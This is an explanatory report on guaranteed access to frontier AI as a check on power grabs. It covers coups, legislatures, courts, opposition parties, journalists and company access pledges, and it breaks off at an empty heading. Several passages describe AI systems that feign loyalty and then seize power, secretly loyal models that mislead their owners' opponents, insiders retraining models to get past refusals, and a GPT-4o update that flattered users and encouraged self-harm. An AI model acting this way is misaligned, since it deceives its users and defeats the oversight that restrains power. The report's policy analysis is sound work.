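# Guaranteed broad access to frontier AI as a check on concentrated power

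## What access to frontier AI means and why it bears on power

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude), OpenAI (the maker of GPT) and Google. Not everyone outside these companies can use the same models as the people inside. An internal model is one that its developer uses but has not released to outside users. A public model is one that any ordinary customer can use. The access lag is the gap between the two, which can be measured in time or in capability.

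Some researchers think a lag in access to frontier AI could become a constitutional matter, rather than the commercial one it would be for most technologies. Legislatures, courts, opposition parties and journalists may struggle to hold governments and large companies to account if those governments and companies have far better AI. One proposed remedy is to guarantee these institutions, or everyone, access to AI comparable to what developers and ruling authorities use.

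### Why an obedient system strengthens its operator

Much technical work on AI safety aims at intent alignment. The researcher Paul Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is intent-aligned if it "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition covers only the AI's motive, so an intent-aligned system can still make mistakes. The definition also doesn't require the person giving the instructions to be decent, law-abiding or elected.

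In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma about future systems that outdo humans at virtually all intellectual work. If such a system has aims of its own, it may take power for itself. If it does what its operators want, it will pursue their bad aims as capably as their good ones. A would-be dictator gets little use out of a system that ignores instructions, so successful alignment makes the dictator's plan workable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some alignment methods could in principle avoid raising the risk of misuse, but they argue that many current ones plausibly raise it.

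Failed alignment would offer no protection either. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, considers a system that only pretends to be loyal. Such a system might help plotters stage a coup and then seize power from them.

Obedience matters because seizing or abusing power has so far taken many people, and people can refuse. A general needs soldiers, a president needs officials who will carry out orders, and both need the public to keep working. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that even totalitarian states need humans to staff the security apparatus. It argues that states serve their citizens largely because they depend on them, and that the need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers gave governments a reason to fund schools and extend political rights. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought,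 gave the example of Ghana, where discontent after a military coup spread so widely through society that the country ended up with a more democratic government again.

With sufficiently capable AI, someone trying to seize power would no longer need other people's cooperation, because software could do the work of clerks and analysts and robots could replace soldiers. Complete automation might not be necessary. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so a minority of the army can prevail if everyone else believes the outcome is settled. He reasons that a plotter could likewise succeed with 10 percent of military AI systems secretly loyal, provided the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. All of this assumes very advanced AI. Forethought's argument concerns systems that surpass top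 human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Three of its four military scenarios also require the state's armed forces to have already deployed military AI. In the fourth, the plotters rapidly and secretly build their own force.

One response is to build refusal back into the models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's models should behave, asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab requires, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that AI companies often use "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. Those versions would not provide this check, and they are most accessible to people inside the companies, whom the check is meant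 to restrain.

### Exclusive access

Obedient AI could replace the people whose help a ruler needs. It could also outmanoeuvre the people who stand in the ruler's way, which is where access matters. Exclusive access means that only one person or small group can use a powerful AI capability.

Davidson's example is the executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually strips the courts and the legislature of their independence. These struggles are long, and both sides gain and lose ground. He notes that opponents had the head of state in jail at one point during Venezuela's slide into autocracy. The struggle would be much less even if one side had superb AI advice on strategy, propaganda and constitutional loopholes, and could deny the other side anything similar.

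Forethought expects access to narrow both between companies and within them. Between companies, rising costs push smaller developers out, a company that automates its own research may pull away from its rivals, and a government might merge the leading projects into one. Within a company, executives could cite productivity to demand unmonitored use of the best model, and could steer computing power towards their own projects. Human researchers need the best models for their work today, but they would not once AI does the research, and a handful of leaders might then be the only people with access. Those leaders might also be able to hide how capable their systems had become. Forethought reasons that if everyone had the same capabilities, different actors could keep each other in check and a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, an idea that proposals for guaranteed access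 build on.

This argument needs some qualification. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, because one must also explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. Advocates of access attribute that failure to the worse tools available to those who would do the correcting. It is less clear whether better tools would be enough. A supreme court with the best model in the world would still command no troops, and if the troops were machines that answered to the president, nobody in the ranks would take the court's side. Access helps institutions match an opponent's reasoning and planning, but on its own it does little to restore the check that human soldiers provide when they can refuse orders.

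Wide access also increases the risk of misuse, which is the deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, for example through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A capability that helps a watchdog find a security flaw in a ministry's software will also help a criminal find it. Developers therefore add safeguards (refusal training, filters and monitoring) to stop models from helping with harmful requests. Anyone proposing broad access has to explain what would happen to these safeguards.

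### The forms of access

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, break access down into who gets it, which parts of a model they get, and what they may do with those parts, such as sending the model questions, inspecting its workings or training it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) places release options on a spectrum from fully closed to fully open. Where power is at stake, it also matters who can monitor use under each option and who can end it.

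Internal use is the most closed form of access. The developer's staff get the model first and with the fewest restrictions. Kwon and Casper describe employees who may be able to rewrite a system's instructions, and systems that can read the company's code and launch training runs, often with reduced safeguards. The developer monitors this use itself and decides when to stop it. Outsiders learn only what the company chooses or is legally required to disclose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both call for quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either for independent verification. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also describes outside oversight as limited, and lists what companies should report about their internal models' capabilities, uses, safety measures and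 governance.

In the United States, early government access to frontier models rests on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the federal government a model up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are capable enough at cyber operations to be covered. The order calls for confidentiality and limits on use, but it doesn't specify who would keep a record of what officials do with the model. It rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer can end the arrangement by declining to take part. The order assigns tasks to executive agencies and gives Congress and the courts no role, so early access goes to the executive branch, which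 advocates of equal access are often most anxious to see checked.

Vetted access means release only to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the model on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, and by default the company keeps data from their use for 30 days for safety monitoring. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* form requires identification and a description of the applicant's professional use. The terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, an earlier name for the programme, let OpenAI suspend or end a customer's access in its "sole discretion", without a refund. Approved users therefore get a more capable model, but the supplier can see their work and cut off their access.

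The public mostly uses frontier AI through an interface that the developer controls, known as an API (application programming interface). The model stays on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests and get answers back. Chat apps work in much the same way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains that the developer can therefore monitor use, cap it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or discontinue the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how this control helped in April 2025, when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and then went back to the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

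A government can also restrict access to models that a company runs. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Mythos 5, which was open only to vetted users. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice that Willison (2026) reproduced.

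With open weights, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, and anyone with enough hardware can run the model and change it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the developer then has no central point from which to observe use. Developers can embed identifying marks that help trace a modified copy to its source, but these marks are harder to maintain once the weights are public. Nobody can end the use either. If a website stops hosting the files, the model becomes harder to find, but existing copies keep working. Users can also remove the safeguards, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models have been modified for that purpose. A model that no one can monitor or switch off would appeal to a journalist or an opposition party under a hostile government, and to a criminal for the same reason.

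### Four ways in which access can fall short

A developer or a government could promise "comparable" access and still leave its critics well behind. The shortfall can take four forms.

- A weaker model: Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview broadly outperformed Claude Opus 4.6, which the public could use, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported.
- A later date: selected organisations got Mythos Preview at the start of April 2026, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, while the public waited for Fable 5 until 9 June, by the dates that Asia Times gives.
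- Less inference compute, the computing power spent on running a model: at Mythos 5.2's starting price of $40 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, $10,000 buys a customer at most 250 million tokens, while the developer's leaders can assign the model a data centre.
- Tighter restrictions on use: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit some work in cybersecurity and biology.

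How much each shortfall matters depends on the task. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6 percent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 percent for Mythos 5.2, so the safeguards barely lower performance there. A reporter reviewing procurement contracts would probably not notice them. But a parliament's technical staff might lose the capability they need to find out whether someone has broken into its network.

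Compute is the easiest of the four to overlook. Inference compute limits how many copies of a model can run and how long they can work on a problem. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could likely afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level system. An opposition party that got the same model on the same day but could only afford to run fifty copies would not have meaningfully comparable access.

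### The main views

People disagree about who should have access to frontier AI. Some would give the institutions that check power equal access. In Forethought's version, developers would share capabilities with multiple independent stakeholders so that no small group has powerful AI to itself. Others would give everyone access, through public models or open weights. A third group would start with vetted users and widen access as safeguards improve. The three groups also disagree about how far public models lag behind internal ones, whether developers can prevent misuse while access is broad, who grants access and can withdraw it, and whether access would restrain the powerful.

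## Equal access for the institutions that check power

Some AI capabilities are too dangerous to give to everyone, but keeping them secret would leave a few people with exclusive access. The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends sharing each capability as widely as its dangers allow and never leaving any of them with a single actor. If a capability can't go to the public, it should go to a range of independent people and institutions that can monitor one another.

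### Coup risk and proliferation risk

Forethought weighs the risk that a small group will use a capability to seize power (coup risk) against the risk that terrorists or foreign adversaries will get hold of it (proliferation risk). It sets out both risks in a matrix, according to who can use the capability.

Giving a dangerous AI capability to several trusted actors is a compromise between opening it to the public and restricting it to one actor. Public access keeps any small group from having an overwhelming advantage, but it also lets terrorists use the capability. Restricting it to one actor makes it harder for terrorists to get, but the risk of a coup is then very high, and Forethought strongly recommends against this. Several trusted actors can use the capability to watch and resist each other, while most outsiders still can't get it.

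If nobody is meant to have access to a dangerous capability, Forethought considers it essential that nobody can circumvent the safeguards. A developer could train its model to refuse to design weapons for anyone, including its own staff, but the model would still be able to design them, and some people are better placed than others to get past the refusal. A chief executive might demand a copy without safeguards, or have someone retrain the model so that it complies. The rule would then in practice give access to one person, perhaps without anyone else knowing.

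Forethought suggests requiring several people's permission to use a model without safeguards, or never training such a model. But technical staff often retrain models for their research, and any retraining could produce a version that no longer follows the original rules. Forethought calls for more research on this problem. Until someone solves it, limiting models without safeguards to a short list of known users may be safer than a ban that a senior insider can break.

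The matrix doesn't determine how long that list should be. Each person added to it is another target for a foreign intelligence service to bribe or hack. If a capability does lasting harm once it leaks, such as the ability to design a biological weapon, sharing it with five hundred trusted people may be little better than publishing it.

### A different rule for each capability

Military capabilities would stay the most restricted. Forethought would not share them widely and would have several government bodies oversee their development and deployment. Private companies should need government supervision to research weapons that could enable a coup, and a government project should answer to both the executive and the legislature. Factories that could quickly switch to making weapons, such as automated drone plants, also need oversight, whatever they make today. Under this rule, a parliament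 could inspect a weapons programme without getting access to a model that designs weapons.

Cyber capabilities would go first to the people who secure critical systems, especially inside AI developers and the military. Organisations that oversee a developer also need early protection, since a developer that could break into its regulator's network would be hard to regulate. Once the most important systems are secure, access would widen, so that no small group keeps a monopoly on hacking. But a defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and could instead keep it secret for later use, so Forethought wants several parties to monitor the defensive work.

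An executive whose AI does all the AI research could have it build a system with a secret loyalty, meaning one that appears to serve its users but actually serves someone else. An auditor with a weaker model might not be able to detect it. Forethought would therefore share AI research capabilities with employees on several teams, outside auditors and government AI safety institutes. No small group of executives should be far ahead of them, whether through better models or more computing power.

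Strategy, the broadest category, includes the work of lawyers, campaign managers, lobbyists and civil servants, as well as forecasting and persuasion. Forethought wants developers to make strategic capabilities public wherever possible. It thinks wide sharing is unlikely to be catastrophic, whereas a single actor with superhuman political advice might win landslide elections. It admits that nobody knows how far AI will outdo humans at politics. If the advantage turns out to be small, both the benefits and the downsides of equal access will be smaller.

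The rule for strategy matters most to courts, political parties and newspapers, whose work is largely reading, arguing and planning. For these institutions, Forethought's position is close to access for everyone. It falls back on sharing with selected institutions when publication would enable misuse or cause disruption.

This assumes that developers can separate one capability from another within a single model. Anthropic already does this to some extent by applying different safeguards to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Political strategy would be harder to separate because, as Forethought notes, no sharp line divides some steps towards a coup from legal activities such as lobbying, so a single conversation may not reveal what the user is planning.

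### Who the trusted actors are

If developers hold back a strategy capability from the public, Forethought wants them to share it with trusted actors, who could include:

- the developer's board and a large number of its employees
- auditors, regulators and evaluators
- people in both the executive and the legislature, from more than one party
- officials from trusted foreign governments and international organisations
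- journalists, civil society groups and academics

The list doesn't name courts, although the report gives them a role elsewhere. It suggests that courts should help oversee any centralised government AI project, and that a court might be able to veto unlawful orders to autonomous weapons.

Trusted actors should get the same level of access as the head of state and the executives of the AI project. This standard is demanding because it compares an institution's access with the best access anyone in the country has, rather than with an ordinary customer's. A parliament with the best public model would still not meet this standard if the president had a better internal model or far more inference compute.

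Even the same model might not serve both sides equally well. Forethought warns that a secretly loyal system could give its owner's opponents misleading advice. A legislature would run this risk if it investigated a developer using that developer's own model. Using models from several developers would reduce the risk, unless one company's models were far more capable than the others'.

When trusted actors don't get a capability, Forethought proposes, as a fallback, letting them monitor how others use it. The developer would save logs and transcripts and share them with several trusted actors. A committee could then learn that the president had asked the model how to postpone an election, but it would not have an equally good adviser to help it respond. It would also need AI to read the logs, since no human staff could keep up with thousands of copies of a model working around the clock.

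### Legislatures

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) describes what legislatures might do with better tools. It focuses on AI in the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement. Developers are badly placed to police these uses because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data, and legislatures often lack the access and staff to do so. Under the June 2026 executive order, parts of the executive branch can get frontier models before other users do.

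Under these proposals, agencies would keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, which would count as federal records. Software would scan AI behaviour and flag anything suspicious to a congressional committee or to a court like those that authorise foreign intelligence surveillance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, would get more capacity to examine AI in national security, and whistleblowers in that field would have a clearer right to talk to Congress. Forethought argues that AI is in principle easier to audit than an official, because it writes out its reasoning and creates records automatically. That holds only if the written reasoning reflects what the system is doing.

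Forethought also wants lawmakers and judges to use AI more themselves so that they can understand the flags they receive. It would give them training, custom tools and technical experts on fellowships. It would also bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a GAO team that took on part of that work has grown from 49 staff to more than 100, but one expert calls it only "better than nothing".

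The US House of Representatives has moved quickly for a legislature. It banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2024 and announced its adoption the following year, according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, found that the House had bought 6,000 Copilot licences and that about half were in use by August 2026. House staff may also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. One subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and to help write the questions. People familiar with House operations told the reporters that the House adopted AI partly to keep pace with the executive, because Congress could not otherwise perform "effective oversight". House language quoted in POPVOX Foundation's *Next Steps on New AI Rules* also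 mentions oversight, but in reference to tools for drafting, analysing and comparing legislation.

Every Senate employee can use Copilot Chat and is entitled to one free licence for either Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise, under a March 2026 memo reproduced in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. Copilot Chat works only with what the user pastes in and doesn't search email or shared folders. Senate offices are not authorised to use any of the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate, McDaniel (2026) reported in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off*. These include agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks without supervision. Chen (2026), in *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned*, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Code. Committee aides who handle classified material would oversee military and intelligence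 AI, but it is unclear how they may use the approved chatbots, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*.

The Senate's own rules cause much of this shortfall. Anthropic already sells Claude Code to ordinary customers, so a law requiring developers to offer Congress equal access would not put it on a Senate laptop. The Senate has reason for caution, because an agent that can read a senator's email is a serious security risk if someone hijacks it. But slow reviews are harder to defend. Aubrey Wilson of POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology, told House appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) that approval of a new tool often takes more than a year, and that some applications never get a formal answer. A model that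 waits a year for approval will be well behind the frontier when staff get it.

Wilson asked for $2.15 million: $1 million for an office to train House staff, $650,000 for eight support agencies to try AI tools, and $500,000 for faster security reviews. The agencies include the Congressional Budget Office and the Congressional Research Service, and Wilson argues that they lack the innovation offices and coordination that their executive-branch counterparts have. These are small sums for a national legislature, so money is probably not the main obstacle at this stage.

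Outsiders cannot easily compare Congress's access to AI with the executive branch's. FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* reports that neither chamber publishes a list of approved tools. FedScoop also found that several developers offer their models to federal agencies for a dollar a year or less, but could not establish whether Congress gets the same terms. A guarantee of equal access would need a public record of the access each branch has.

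### Opposition parties

An opposition party has the most to lose from the gradual executive coup that Davidson describes. With a model comparable to the government's, it could work out what a bill would allow when combined with existing emergency powers, anticipate the government's next move, and prepare a legal challenge. Governments have ministries for this analysis, while opposition members often have a handful of aides. Amber Hulse, a Republican state senator in South Dakota, where lawmakers have no full-time staff, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that she uses AI for almost everything, including policy research and writing legislation. She is not in the opposition, but her case shows how much AI can add to a small office.

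In the US Senate, the free licences go to every employee, whichever party they work for. Some opposition members also build their own tools. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reports that the office of Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, built a bot from all his public writings to keep track of his positions.

Equal licences don't guarantee equal usefulness. The version of Copilot in the House refuses to criticise parties, politicians or political groups. The rule applies to every party, but it restricts the opposition more, because much of an opposition's job is to criticise the government, while a governing party can also issue orders and spend money. Staff can use another chatbot for now. If an institution had only one approved frontier model, whoever wrote the model's safeguards would decide which political work it could help with.

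### Courts

A judge who reviews government action may soon face lawyers with excellent AI. Forethought expects leaders to use AI to find loopholes in constitutional safeguards and to write careful justifications for illegal orders. A court with a comparable model could test those arguments, look for precedents that neither side cited, and search large numbers of documents for any that contradict the official account. If courts also received automated flags about government AI, as Forethought's later proposals suggest, they would need technical help to interpret the flags.

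More than 60 percent of the U.S. federal judges who answered a survey in late 2025 had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than a quarter used it daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026). Researchers at Northwestern University, working with the New York City Bar Association, surveyed a random sample of 502 judges and got 112 replies. Because most of the judges didn't reply, the true figures could be quite different, especially if judges interested in AI were more willing to answer.

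The survey *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) found that one in three judges permit AI use in their chambers and one in four have no official policy. Thomsen's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* adds that 61.1 percent had not been offered training or did not know whether they had. The judiciary's interim guidance from July 2025 aims to allow use and experimentation while protecting the independence of the courts, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to Senator Chuck Grassley. But a federal judge quoted in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* called the courts "woefully deficient" at vetting AI platforms and training judges to use them.

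England and Wales have gone further towards a common standard. In April 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) announced that judges could use Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their official devices. In *Courts*, a written answer to Parliament, the justice minister Sarah Sackman (2025) confirmed that judges, like civil servants in the Ministry of Justice, have secure versions of Copilot. This is equal access of a sort between judges and a ministry whose decisions they may have to review. But Copilot is an ordinary office assistant, and the arrangement doesn't cover whatever the security services or AI developers may be using.

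### Journalists and foreign governments

Forethought's 2026 proposals include an organisation that would track government AI from public sources. It would automatically monitor executive orders, emergency declarations, procurement decisions and changes to what is classified. It would file systematic freedom-of-information requests for contracts and usage logs, and publish what it found. With a good AI model, a small newsroom could do this across hundreds of agencies.

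Journalists have no equivalent of the Senate's free licences, and newspapers generally buy AI on the developer's terms. Better models would help reporters only with material they can obtain. The Washington Post's investigation of Congress depended on internal policies its reporters had obtained and interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff. Forethought concedes that civil society will find it hardest to monitor classified work, which may be where monitoring matters most.

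Foreign governments have an interest in preventing a coup in the country that leads in AI. Forethought warns that rapid progress could give that country extreme dominance, so people who seized power there might effectively control the rest of the world. An ally with access could check a developer's claims about its models, protect its own networks and avoid negotiating at a severe disadvantage. Ideally, Forethought says, allies would help oversee any centralised American project. It cites the Quebec Agreement of 1943 as a precedent for sharing decisions. In that agreement, Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against other countries without each other's consent.

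Foreign governments also present the clearest conflict between coup risk and proliferation risk. Forethought wants "trusted" foreign governments to have access and adversaries to be kept out, but alliances change. An ally's government could also fall to a coup, and its new leaders would inherit the model. In that case, sharing strategic advice would be less dangerous than sharing military research, which fits Forethought's different rules for the two.

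### Could politicians abuse their access?

Some elected autocrats started out in opposition. A party leader with a frontier model could use it to manipulate voters, smear rivals or plan a power grab after winning office. Giving every party such a model might therefore help several would-be autocrats.

Forethought's proposals offer several answers to the concern that a political party might abuse its access. Each party's opponents would have the same model and could use it to expose abuse. Developers would train models to follow the law, and government AI would not serve partisan interests. Forethought also expects that many people who might seize power would try only if they had an easy chance, which shared access makes less likely. The most persuasive reply is probably that withholding AI from the opposition would not stop the government from abusing it, since the government would still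 have access.

These answers depend on someone enforcing the rules, and the record in Congress is poor. House guidance bars staff from entering constituents' personal information into a chatbot or letting one finalise legislation. Most of the staff who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer's reporters didn't know the rules, and nobody could name a case of formal discipline for breaking them. If legislators had far more capable models, their own institutions might not notice misuse.

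Outside monitoring would be stricter, but it could expose the opposition's plans. Forethought wants several actors to monitor the use of dangerous capabilities. If those actors included the executive or the governing party, they could read the opposition's plans in its logs, and so could the developer if it held the logs. An opposition party might reasonably prefer a weaker model that nobody else could monitor. As a compromise, software could scan for serious misuse, such as an attempted hack, and a court could decide whether any person may read the transcript. Forethought proposes automated flags for government AI, and a similar system could cover parties if the scanning software were trustworthy.

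### Who decides which actors are trusted?

Whoever chooses the trusted actors could defeat the purpose of having them. A president who controlled the list could admit loyal legislators, a friendly newspaper and a compliant auditor, and then claim that many independent people had access. A developer could leave out its harshest critics on security grounds.

Access could be tied to an office rather than to a named person. Forethought comes close to this when it recommends sharing sensitive information with "multiple people from all major parties" in the legislature. Voters and parties, not the government, would then determine which opposition politicians qualified. It would still matter who defined "major", because the definition could exclude a fast-growing new party.

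Granting access by office works less well for journalists. The law defines who is a judge or a member of parliament, but in many democracies anyone can be a journalist, and a government that licensed reporters could refuse licences to its critics. If several bodies chose independently, a newspaper rejected by the government could still qualify through a university or a press association. A simpler solution is to release to everyone the capabilities that are safe to release, because then nobody needs approval to use them. Forethought prefers this approach for strategy capabilities, which reporters would use most.

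Forethought hopes that leaders will agree to strong rules before they know who will be in a position to seize power. A party in office today might guarantee the opposition access to frontier AI because it expects to be in opposition itself one day. That incentive is weakest for a leader who intends to stop holding elections.

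## Access for everyone: company promises, public entitlements and open weights

If everyone can use a frontier model, no government or company has to draw up a list of trusted actors, and nobody can fill that list with friends. A new political party gets the same model as an old one, and a reporter needs no licence. Nobody has to predict who will matter, either. An accountant who notices next year that a ministry's figures don't add up is unlikely to be on a list written today.

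### A public that can notice and push back

Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that most people are not "Bad Guys", so if everyone has the full power of AI, the many who want to protect society can find threats and deal with them. This argument relies on well-meaning people outnumbering malicious ones. It works better for exposing corruption, which one honest person can do, than for preventing biological attacks, since one malicious person can be enough to carry one out.

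A list of approved users for cybersecurity models can miss the volunteers who often maintain the open-source code that companies and governments rely on. The programmer antirez wrote in July 2026 that maintainers outside the vetted programmes can't find all the bugs they otherwise could, while people with the right interests will get hold of frontier cyber models anyway. He gives no figures, but his argument is plausible, since an AI developer choosing which defenders get access will think of banks and power companies before volunteers.

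People also face the state individually, often without a lawyer. Frazier (2026), in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, reports that having a lawyer in a US deportation case lowers the chance of removal by 35 percentage points. He also cites research by Julian Nyarko of Stanford, in which law professors preferred an AI's answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75 percent of the time. If everyone facing deportation or eviction had advice that good, officials would have to defend many more of their decisions. But the 35-point figure is for human lawyers, who also question witnesses and argue before a judge, so a chatbot would probably help less.

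Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, applies this reasoning to society as a whole. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay about superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), he calls the balance of power "the foundation of safety". According to PPC Land's summary, he argues that the courts would be unfair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everybody had one. He makes the same argument about hacking and business competition.

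PPC Land objects that Zuckerberg leaves out the case in between, where access is broad but unequal. For example, a tenant might have a free chatbot while the landlord has a thousand AI agents. This case matters most because it is the most likely. Shimabukuro (2026) describes a different objection from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralised AI for decades. In his view, people who all use Meta's system do not act as a check on Meta, though they may limit one another's power.

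### What the companies have promised

A company can promise people access to AI, or it can promise only that they will benefit from it. OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund, for example, would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. A dividend from the fund would make citizens richer but no better able to check the government's accounts. Even a promise of access doesn't help much unless people know which model they will get, when, at what price, and whether the company can take it away.

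OpenAI initially focused on sharing AI's benefits. In its 2016 and 2017 filings, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, it said it wanted them to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its 2018 Charter commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, "benefits all of humanity". It also commits OpenAI to avoiding uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". But the Charter doesn't promise that anyone outside the company will be able to use AGI. OpenAI could keep the system to itself, use it to invent medicines, sell those cheaply, and plausibly claim to have benefited everyone.

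Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, goes much further in *Our principles*. He writes that the company wants "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible", with plenty of computing power, and that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI alone. But he warns that OpenAI may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which could mean less access while society deals with a new danger. OpenAI would presumably decide when to do this, although Altman promises to be open about any change in the principles.

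OpenAI's policy statements are more specific and promise less. Lehane (2025), the company's head of policy, set out a "Right to AI" in *To get AI right, it should be a right*. He wanted free, useful tools for everyone, but explicitly not "unmediated access to the most advanced frontier systems". OpenAI took the same position in its April 2026 industrial policy proposals. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, quotes the company as saying that taking part in the AI economy "should not depend on access to the most powerful models". Even these proposals are not commitments, since OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes them as "intentionally early and exploratory". In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) supports affordable access to "useful AI" and points out that ChatGPT is available for free.

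All of this sets a minimum level of access. A minimum makes sense if the aim is to help people find work or start a business, but it is poorly suited to checking power, which depends on how a citizen's AI compares with the government's. A free chatbot could improve every year and still fall further behind the models that officials and AI executives use. Forethought's standard for trusted actors is a relative one, since it calls for them to have the same access as the head of state.

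The Decoder also noted that, in his principles, Altman contrasts a handful of companies controlling superintelligence with people holding it in a decentralised way, but doesn't offer a range of competing providers as an alternative. OpenAI could therefore give everyone AGI, call this decentralisation, and remain the company they all depend on.

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman have since proposed narrowing the gap by limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The proposal appears in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, which also credits competition with helping to prevent a concentration of power. Such limits could do more to balance power than a better free chatbot, provided they applied to internal models as well as public ones.

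### Compute as an entitlement or an auction

Altman's most concrete idea, and one of his oldest, is "universal basic compute". In a May 2024 podcast interview quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People*, he wondered whether it might work better than a universal basic income. Everyone would get a share of the computing power of GPT-7, a future model, and could use it, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he didn't give further details.

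The idea usefully covers inference compute as well as access to a model. But the right to resell could undo the equal distribution. People short of money would sell their slices, and a company or a government could buy up millions of them. Banning resale would prevent this, but it would also make the slice nearly worthless to anyone who doesn't want to use AI. Frazier's concern is that a single private company would control the whole scheme.

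Zuckerberg promises free versions of Meta's AI for billions of people. Those who want more compute would pay for it through a "dynamic auction mechanism", which he says will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price. Auctions generally give scarce compute to the highest bidders. The price may well be low when compute is plentiful. But in a constitutional crisis, the government and the opposition might both want all the compute they could get, and only the government could bid with tax revenue. Zuckerberg doesn't give the auction's terms, so nobody can tell whether it would protect small bidders.

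Zuckerberg acknowledges that compute will always be finite. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, quotes his proposal that technology companies build enough compute to train self-improving AI while committing "the significant majority" of it to people's individual goals. The companies would decide on the split. Even a small minority of Meta's compute, in the hands of a few executives, would be far more than any newspaper could afford.

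Goodman argues that wide distribution of models means little while so few firms own the hardware. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle together reportedly hold more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and Meta is trying to catch up. She would borrow from the regulation of telephone networks and utilities. Under common carrier rules, for instance, a company must serve all customers on fair terms. If these rules covered computing power, a cloud company could not turn away an opposition party because the government disliked it. This duty would be more useful to the party than a promise in an essay because the party could enforce it in court.

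### Anthropic, Google and silent changes

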